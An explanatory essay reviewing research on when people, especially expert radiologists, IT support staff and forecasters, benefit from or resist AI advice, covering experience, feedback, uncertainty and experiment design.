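If experience or skill determined who benefits from an AI, a hospital could give the AI only to the people it would help. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether such traits predicted benefit among 140 radiologists from the experiment on which Agarwal and colleagues based their belief-updating model. They measured error as the difference, on a scale from 0 to 100, between the probability a radiologist gave for a condition and the expert panel's probability. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3.

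Yu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from whether the radiologists had more than six years of experience, specialised in the chest, or had used AI tools before. None of these reliably predicted the gain. When the researchers used all three to divide the radiologists into a group expected to gain more and a group expected to gain less, the first group's error fell by an average of 0.07 points and the second's by 0.09.

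They also tested whether measured skill made a difference, and had to avoid being misled by regression to the mean. Suppose two radiologists are equally good, each with an average error of 10, and the AI has no effect on either. By luck, one has an error of 13 on the cases she reads alone and the other has an error of 7. That luck doesn't carry over to the cases they read with the AI, where both have an error of about 10. The first seems to have gained 3 points and the second to have lost 3, so the AI appears to help weak radiologists and harm strong ones.

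Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another, and found no significant link between the two. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, radiologists whose unaided error was 10 points higher appeared to gain about 3 points more from the AI, a highly significant result. Earlier studies that found the largest gains among the weakest performers may have made the mistake of measuring both on the same cases.

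The radiologists who were best without the AI were generally still the best with it. The size of the AI's error predicted its effect on their accuracy much better than anything about the radiologists did. When the AI was within 20 points of the panel, it reduced radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, it increased their error by 16.8 points.

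Experience may still matter. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the groups, and the AI's average effect was so small that there was little gain to predict. The radiologists also saw only probabilities, with no marks on the image to check.

Other research suggests that less experienced people often do gain more. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, found that trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists generally gained most from software that detects broken bones. Specialists gained less in accuracy, though the software sometimes helped them find subtle injuries or read images faster. A 2025 review, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, examined 13 studies with results for individual readers and found the same tendency in several of them. In one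 study of 18 readers, those with less than five years of experience detected lung nodules about as well with AI assistance as those with ten years or more. But many of the experience groups in the review had only one reader.

A simple explanation for these results is that beginners have more room to improve. Someone who is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points, while someone who is right 70% of the time can gain 30. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* mentions this limit, since the radiologists in that study were already highly accurate on most cases. A beginner can also gain by copying good software, so a large gain does not show that she is better at judging its predictions. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because a reader's years of experience don't depend on how lucky she was with a set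 of scans.

The two reviews cover AI used to read medical images. Their results may not apply to experts who use current language models, which can produce arguments for their answers and help with tasks far outside an expert's own field.

### Ability and aversion

Allen and Choudhury thought that people with moderate experience might gain most from a machine's advice. They reasoned that experience makes people better at judging the advice, quickly at first and then more slowly, but also makes them more averse to taking advice.

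In an invented example, a tool suggests the right solution to a problem, and a worker uses it only if she recognises that it is right and is willing to take it:

| | Recognises that the suggestion is right | Is willing to use it if she does | Uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Some experience | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Veteran | 90% | 70% | 63% |

The veteran is the best judge of the tool's suggestions, but she makes less use of them than the worker in the middle.

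Allen and Choudhury tested the idea at a large Indian technology company, where support staff solve colleagues' computer problems. The company had about 7,000 sets of instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one could take half an hour. A new tool compared the description of a problem with these instructions and listed the most likely matches. After a worker chose a set of instructions and checked details such as the server address, the tool carried them out.

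The experiment included 154 workers with up to 15 years of experience. Most received four problems to solve by hand and almost identical versions to solve with the tool. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this.

Overall, workers solved about the same share of problems with and without the tool. Those with moderate experience did significantly better with it. The most experienced did about as well either way, and the least experienced did worse with the tool than by hand.

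The least and most experienced workers both often turned down correct suggestions and sent the problem back for someone to solve by hand, apparently for different reasons. The least experienced sent back hard problems, which took colleagues of the same grade an average of nine minutes longer than the ones they kept. The most experienced sent back problems that were no harder than the ones they kept. When workers did attempt a problem with the tool, those with more experience were more likely to solve it, which suggests that they were better at using the tool.

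This fits the two opposing forces, though Allen and Choudhury describe the analysis of reasons as exploratory. They could not assign experience, so veterans may differ from beginners in other ways. The company also gave harder problems to higher grades. To account for this, they compared each worker's results with and without the tool, and they found the same pattern within the middle grade alone. The experiment lasted only four hours, and veterans might have become more willing to use the tool after seeing it work for a few weeks.

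Zheng and colleagues' experiments with causal diagrams had raised a similar possibility, that familiarity with a topic makes new information harder to use. But their participants were members of the public giving everyday advice, and few were experts in any of the three senses.

### Three departments in one hospital

The experiments leave out much of what experts do when a machine disagrees with them at work. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on more than 500 hours of observing radiologists in a large American teaching hospital, beginning in 2019. The 40 radiologists worked in three departments, where they diagnosed lung cancer, diagnosed breast cancer, or estimated the age of children's bones to help decide on growth treatment. All were qualified specialists, so the study compared experts with one another.

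Each of the three departments had an AI tool based on neural networks. Radiologists made their own judgement first and then looked at the tool's result, which came without reasons. "I have no idea what it's thinking," one breast radiologist said. In each department, the tool's result differed from the radiologists' judgement in most of the cases the researchers watched.

The lung radiologists used a tool that circled possible nodules on a CT scan, which is a series of images of slices through the body. When the tool circled a spot they had not marked, they investigated by enlarging the area, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and looking at the patient's earlier scans. A white spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks in this way, rejected one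 and added the other two to his diagnosis.

The lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses after such checks and felt more certain of them even when they overruled the tool. When the tool failed to load for one scan, the radiologist called the technician, worked on another case while she waited, and reluctantly finished the report without it.

The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. On a typical day, each radiologist assessed more than 100 patients and had less than three minutes per patient. The tool marked many spots that they had already judged harmless, and after years of this they were convinced that checking the marks was not worth the time. They also found it harder to decide whether a spot was dangerous than to find it, and the tool showed them only where it was.

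The radiologists who estimated bone age did not regularly use their tool's results either, although they had been enthusiastic about it at first. The tool gave only an age and whether that age was normal. A radiologist who disagreed with it had only one X-ray to re-examine, and could not tell whether the tool had relied on the fingers or the wrist, which can develop at different rates.

Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, so years of experience do not explain why one department gained. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the gain to the lung radiologists' investigation of the tool's results, which took time and effort. These radiologists had many images to use in their checks, and they thought the tool detected things that people miss. The checks gave them their own reasons for accepting or rejecting a spot the tool had marked, but never revealed why the tool had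 marked it.

This fits the idea that people check advice when checking takes little effort compared with what they can learn from it. But the departments differed in their diseases, scans, tools and workloads, and three departments are too few to show which difference mattered most. The researchers also did not know what later happened to the patients, so the study can't show that the lung diagnoses became more accurate. The department clearly gained confidence and a way to combine the tool's findings with its own. Without knowing the patients' outcomes, we also can't rule out that the breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of their tool's marks.

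### Why experts resist

Experts may resist a prediction because they are overconfident, which is clearly a mistake. They may also resist it because they have better private information or because they will be responsible if it goes wrong, and neither of these is clearly a mistake.

Experts often have information that a machine lacks. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues became more accurate when they saw patients' clinical histories, which their AI did not have. But private information is a good reason to override a prediction only if it is strong enough, as in the broken leg example. The Indian company's tool included the right instructions among its suggestions for every problem in the experiment, so the veterans' extra knowledge can't have shown that every suggestion would fail.

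Still, the veterans had other risks in mind. They told Allen and Choudhury that computer systems depend on one another, so fixing one problem can make another system fail. The experiment measured only whether a worker solved the problem. In ordinary work, a veteran who solves slightly fewer problems but keeps an important server from failing may be worth more to the company.

Overconfidence probably also explains part of the resistance. The veterans believed they understood the systems much better than junior staff, and their success with the problems they attempted suggests that they did. But to decide whether to follow the tool, they needed to compare themselves with the tool, not with junior staff. The baseball fan makes the same mistake if she ignores the rule because she knows more than her friends. Resistance alone does not prove overconfidence, though. A researcher would also have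 to compare how often experts expect to be right with how often they are.

In the interviews, veterans repeatedly said they would be held responsible if a suggestion caused damage, while a beginner might just click and carry on. "We cannot go blindly before seeing anything," said one with 12 years of experience. People can be wrong about their own motives, and these workers were explaining a pattern that the researchers had described to them. But a radiologist at the American hospital independently gave the same reason for examining every case closely, saying "at the end of the day, you're still responsible".

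Some economists suggest that experts may also reject an AI's advice out of self-interest. A doctor who drops her own diagnosis and adopts the AI's may seem less skilled than the AI, and so easier to replace. This probably mattered little at the Indian company, where workers said they did not feel threatened by the tool and were glad to be rid of dull tasks.

Feeling responsible can also help experts use predictions better. Dratsch says in a news item from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. This seems most likely to work when users can check the machine's advice. A lung radiologist who feels responsible for a diagnosis can scroll through the scan before she accepts a mark. But the Indian company's tool showed its suggestions as short labels, such as "Start AWS Cluster", without the steps it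 would take. A veteran who wanted to be sure those steps were safe had little choice but to do the job by hand.

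## What difference does the task make?

Lebovitz and colleagues observed three hospital departments, and only the lung radiologists made much use of their AI, perhaps partly because its marks were easier to check. Tasks also differ in whether the person or the machine is better at them, whether people find out how their decisions turned out, and how predictable the outcome is. In some tasks, people learn the wrong lesson even from long experience.

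### Who is better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. This gave 370 comparisons between the combination and whichever of the two did better alone.

On average, the combinations did not achieve human-AI synergy. Across the comparisons, the average Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, people with an AI would score 2.3 points lower than the better of the person or the AI alone.

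The value can be negative even when the AI helps people. Suppose people score 60 alone and 70 with an AI that scores 75 by itself. The AI has raised their score by 10 points, but the combination scores 5 points below the AI. In the pooled experiments, people with an AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). The comparison with people alone is more useful when the law or safety requires a person to decide, while the negative value matters more if the AI could decide alone.

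The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
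|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this for the birds. The calculation assumes that each question had two possible answers and that people's mistakes were independent of the AI's. To get 90% of the questions right, people must have chosen correctly in about 86% of their disagreements with the AI, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. For the hotel reviews, they chose correctly in about 60% of disagreements, compared with 69% if they had always followed the AI.

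But the overall pattern could also arise without any skill at deciding whom to trust. In advice experiments, people move on average about 40% of the way towards an adviser's estimate. Suppose they always do this, that errors are independent and neither side runs systematically high or low, and that the typical error is 10 for the better of the two and 18 for the worse. The typical error of the final estimate is then

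√(0.6² × 10² + 0.4² × 18²) ≈ 9.4 if the person is better

√(0.6² × 18² + 0.4² × 10²) ≈ 11.5 if the machine is better

People who lean towards their own judgement do well when that judgement is good. This habit gives better results than the better of the two in the first case, but worse results in the second.

The average was −0.27 when people had to choose among fixed options and 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The difference was statistically significant, although the second estimate comes from only 34 comparisons and its interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work, a person can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show whether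 dividing the work would help with decisions.

These experiments mostly used AI that is now outdated. As AI improves, it will be better than people at more tasks, and people and AI together fell short on tasks of that kind. Goh and colleagues' trial fits this pattern, since GPT-4 alone scored much better than the doctors who used it. But results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

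### Finding out what happened

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that most participants had little chance to learn. The typical study lasted one session, with 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each decision. Only ten of the papers included feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

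Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy with and without feedback. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

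Synergy was clearly negative in studies that gave explanations without feedback. In studies that gave both, the estimate was positive, but its interval includes zero. Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without explanations.

Berger and colleagues think people need feedback to learn when an explanation suggests the AI is right. Suppose an AI judges whether beer reviews are positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. A highlighted "delicious" looks convincing whether the AI is right or wrong. Someone who is shown the right answers may notice that the AI is often wrong when the highlighted word is in a sarcastic sentence. She can then use the highlighting to catch its mistakes.

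However, this evidence is only correlational. None of the 74 papers varied whether participants got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. For example, Bansal and colleagues gave people feedback but also used cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which makes synergy easier to achieve. The estimate for explanations with feedback also comes from only 24 comparisons. Berger and colleagues repeated the main analysis with each of the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the results held, but this can't rule out unrecorded differences. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

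In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) varied both feedback and explanations. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted how likely couples were to want a second date after meeting at a speed-dating event. They saw facts about each couple, such as their ages and how attractive and funny the two had found each other. After predicting for 12 couples, participants saw a model's predictions for the same couples and could revise their own. The model was right about 79% of the time.

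Some participants also saw a chart of the facts that most influenced either the model's predictions in general or its prediction for that couple. In half of the experimental conditions, participants learned after each revised prediction whether the couple had gone on a second date.

Feedback increased the weight that people gave the model's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had a smaller, unreliable effect on this weight. Feedback reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment but had no significant effect in the second. The charts had no detectable effect on accuracy, with or without feedback.

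The experiments therefore did not reproduce the pattern that Berger and colleagues found across studies. They are weak evidence against it, though, because 12 couples may be too few for anyone to learn what a chart reveals about the model's mistakes. Even the typical 30 cases may not be enough to learn which of two judges is better. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a person 70%, with independent mistakes, they will disagree about 11 times in 30 cases. The AI will be right in about seven of those and the person in about four, but two equally good judges could easily split that way by luck.

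Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of predictions that went past the model's figure rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it from 3.2% to 6.6%. People were more likely to move away after they had followed the model and its prediction had turned out worse than their own first guess. This resembles the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found when people saw a model make mistakes. But on average, feedback made people rely more on the dating model, possibly because they could move part of the way towards its prediction instead of facing an all-or-nothing choice.

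### How predictable the outcome is

Even the best model for predicting second dates will often be wrong, because so much depends on things nobody recorded. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found in nine studies with 4,820 participants that people are less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes are hard to predict.

In some of these studies, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants faced forecasting tasks with different amounts of uncertainty and chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, its chance of a perfect forecast fell and participants chose their own predictions more often, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

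Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation is that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12. Suppose a miss feels as bad as its square root. An algorithm that always misses by 4 then feels like a 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but feels like only

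0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.6

Someone who judges forecasts this way will prefer the human forecaster to the algorithm. If the outcome were easy to predict and the algorithm almost never missed, the human would not have this advantage. Other studies in the series support this idea. When two models had the same average performance, participants preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to miss badly.

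Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the consequences of an error. If only the closest forecast wins a contest, an entrant should prefer the method that is sometimes perfect. A shop that loses a pound for each loaf it over-orders or under-orders should prefer the algorithm, because its losses are proportional to the error.

*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, a representative survey about uses such as credit scoring, provides some evidence against the explanation. It did not find that people became less sensitive to each additional error, and it found no link between people's willingness to take risks and how many errors they would accept from an algorithm. But the survey was about the number of wrong decisions, while Dietvorst and Bharti studied how far off a forecast was, so both results could be right.

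In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions of 609 people who managed an imaginary bread shop and chose how many loaves to order each day. Daily demand ranged from 450 to 550 loaves for some participants and from 50 to 950 for others. Nobody knew these ranges in advance. In 30 of the rounds, most participants received an algorithm's recommendation, which they could adopt or reject in favour of their own figure.

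| | Demand easy to predict | Demand hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which people adopted the recommendation | 37.5% | 48.3% |
| Trust in AI before the task (out of 7) | 4.41 | 4.47 |
| Trust in AI after the task (out of 7) | 4.82 | 3.82 |
| Extra profit from always following the algorithm | 3% | 27% |

People used the algorithm more when demand was hard to predict, which made sense because it could help them more. But they also came to trust it less and used it less as the rounds went by. The researchers estimated that people facing unpredictable demand were about 27 percentage points more likely than the others to adopt the first recommendation, but this gap had disappeared by the last few rounds.

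Even the best order looks wrong on most days when demand is this variable. A manager who orders 500 loaves will miss demand by an average of 225 if demand ranges from 50 to 950, but by only 25 if it ranges from 450 to 550. Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged the algorithm by how closely it matched each day's demand, although it was designed to earn the most over time. If so, the two sets of results may be compatible. People who face an uncertain outcome may accept help at first and then lose faith in it as they see its errors. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

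Explaining how the algorithm worked did not increase its use. Participants who received only its recommendation adopted it 45.2% of the time. Those who also saw its calculation step by step adopted it 39.9% of the time, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Those who saw both the calculation and the reasoning behind the design adopted it 35.7% of the time. Altintas and colleagues think that people who could follow the calculation wrongly believed they could do better themselves, much like the allocators at Tapestry. The effects of the explanations did not differ detectably between the two levels of uncertainty.

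Another group saw a running total of the algorithm's profits beside their own. They trusted the algorithm more than people who saw only its recommendation (4.84 compared with 4.09), though they did not use it significantly more. A running total suits an unpredictable task because good and bad luck partly cancel out over many days.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Early in the twentieth century, a doctor in New York was famous for recognising typhoid fever before other doctors could. He believed the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue, and he often predicted typhoid. His predictions were always right because he was spreading the disease from patient to patient with his unwashed hands.

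Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, explain how experience can mislead by comparing the setting where people learn something with the setting where they apply it. In a kind environment, the two match closely, and feedback is plentiful and accurate. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading, or the cases people learned from differ systematically from the ones they now face. Hogarth and colleagues argue that people can develop accurate intuitions only in kind environments, though a kind environment doesn't guarantee that they will.

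Whether an environment is wicked is a different question from how predictable the outcome is. The doctor's environment was wicked even though his predictions of typhoid always came true. Weather forecasts for ten days ahead are often wrong, but a forecaster who makes one every day can learn how often.

The Learning Spy blog post *is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth's example of a meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop and gets prompt, accurate feedback. Suppose she now also receives a daily forecast from an AI that can't explain itself. On ten days, the AI puts the chance of rain at 30%, but she raises it to 60% because the wind is coming off the sea. If it rains on six of those days, her average Brier score is 0.24 and the AI's is 0.33 (lower is better). Ten days are too few to show whether she should trust her judgement about sea winds over the AI's, but after a year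 she will have a good idea.

She can learn this without knowing why the AI chose 30%. Learning is easier because the rain does not depend on her forecast and she sees the result whether or not she agreed with the AI. It is harder for rare events, such as a storm that comes once in 20 years. And if the developers replace the AI with a new version every few months, part of her experience is with a model she no longer uses.

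A judge who decides whether to release defendants before trial can check a prediction only for those she releases. She may find out whether they returned to court and whether the police arrested them again, but she can't find out what the defendants she detained would have done. Hogarth and colleagues describe the same problem for a manager who hires only people with high test scores and never sees how well the others would have worked.

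Suppose a risk tool rates 100 defendants as safe to release, but the judge detains them because they have no fixed address. The tool was broadly right if ten of them would have missed their court date, and the judge was if 60 would have, but her records look the same either way because she detained all 100. After 20 years on the bench she may feel sure that people without an address don't come back to court, and if she is wrong, she could not have learned that from her experience.

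The feedback the judge does get is also one-sided. If she follows the tool and releases a man who then attacks someone, she will probably hear about it, but she won't find out if a man she detained would have harmed no one. Hogarth and colleagues discuss the related "hot stove effect", in which people avoid whatever once turned out badly and so never discover that it was usually safe. A judge who had one bad experience with a certain kind of defendant might stop releasing such people, whatever the tool recommended.

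The people who build the tool also lack outcomes for the defendants whom judges detained. Researchers could fill part of this gap if a court assigned cases to judges at random. Lenient judges would then release some defendants of the kind that strict judges detain, and researchers could see how those defendants behave. A judge can't learn this from her own cases, however many she decides.

Hogarth and colleagues recommend making environments kinder where possible. In earlier work by Hogarth and Soyer, people who watched a simulation produce one outcome after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. A judge could use a simulation to see what a 20% risk looks like over hundreds of releases, but she could not learn from it whether the tool's 20% is right for the people she detains unless someone had first collected that information.

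### What participants in experiments can know

People in an experiment also need enough information to make a good decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that participants often don't get it. In their view, researchers can call people's decisions biased only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from what the experiment provided. They examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI. Of the 39 that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions, only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

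Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants lose 50 cents each time they book a late flight or turn down one that would have been on time. They learn that the AI is right 80% of the time and see what the researchers call its "confidence", but they don't learn exactly what "confidence" means or how often flights are late.

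Suppose, in a simplified version without the confidence figure, that the AI correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts that a particular flight will be late. If 10% of all flights are late, then out of every 100 flights, the AI predicts delays for 8 that are late and 18 that are punctual. The chance that this flight will be late is 8/26, or about 31%, so a participant should book it. If half of all flights are late, the chance is 80% and she should not. Without knowing how common delays are, she can't tell whether to book it, and researchers who say that she relied on the AI too much or too little are judging her by information she did not have.

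Researchers can also be wrong to treat every accepted mistake as a sign of poor judgement. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time uses an AI that is right 80% of the time. If she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time, even though one in five of her decisions will then count as over-reliance.

When someone clearly could have done better, researchers may want to know where she went wrong. The person choosing flights might start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the AI's prediction, give it too much or too little weight, or form the right belief and still choose badly. Hullman and colleagues point out that an experiment can separate these mistakes only if it fully defines the problem. Otherwise, participants may each be solving a different problem.

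They also recommend that researchers judge people's answers by the rule that determined their pay. Ahn and colleagues paid participants according to the squared error of their predictions, but their main measure of accuracy was the absolute error. Suppose a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date. These are the expected errors of two possible answers:

| | Squared error | Absolute error |
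|---|---|---|
| Answering 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Answering 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The payment rewarded people for giving the true probability, but the main measure made exaggerated answers look more accurate. Ahn and colleagues also measured squared error as a check. Still, an answer that overshoots the model's prediction can count as better or worse depending on which rule researchers use to score it.

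The objection does not change Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combinations of people and AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone, but it does affect the explanation. Participants who don't know how accurate they and the AI are have no reason to leave the decision to whichever is better, so low synergy need not mean that they reasoned badly. Berger and colleagues similarly argue that studies without feedback underestimate what people could achieve. Feedback could supply some of the missing information, though Hullman and colleagues note that people learn little from a single case and would need many.

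People outside the laboratory often lack this information too. A doctor who sees a 31% risk of death may not know how often the software is right about patients like hers, so experiments that leave participants equally uninformed may be a fair guide to how well she will do. Her hospital could provide the information that most of the studies left out by telling her how many patients with a predicted risk of about 31% died and, when doctors disagreed with the software, whose estimates were closer.
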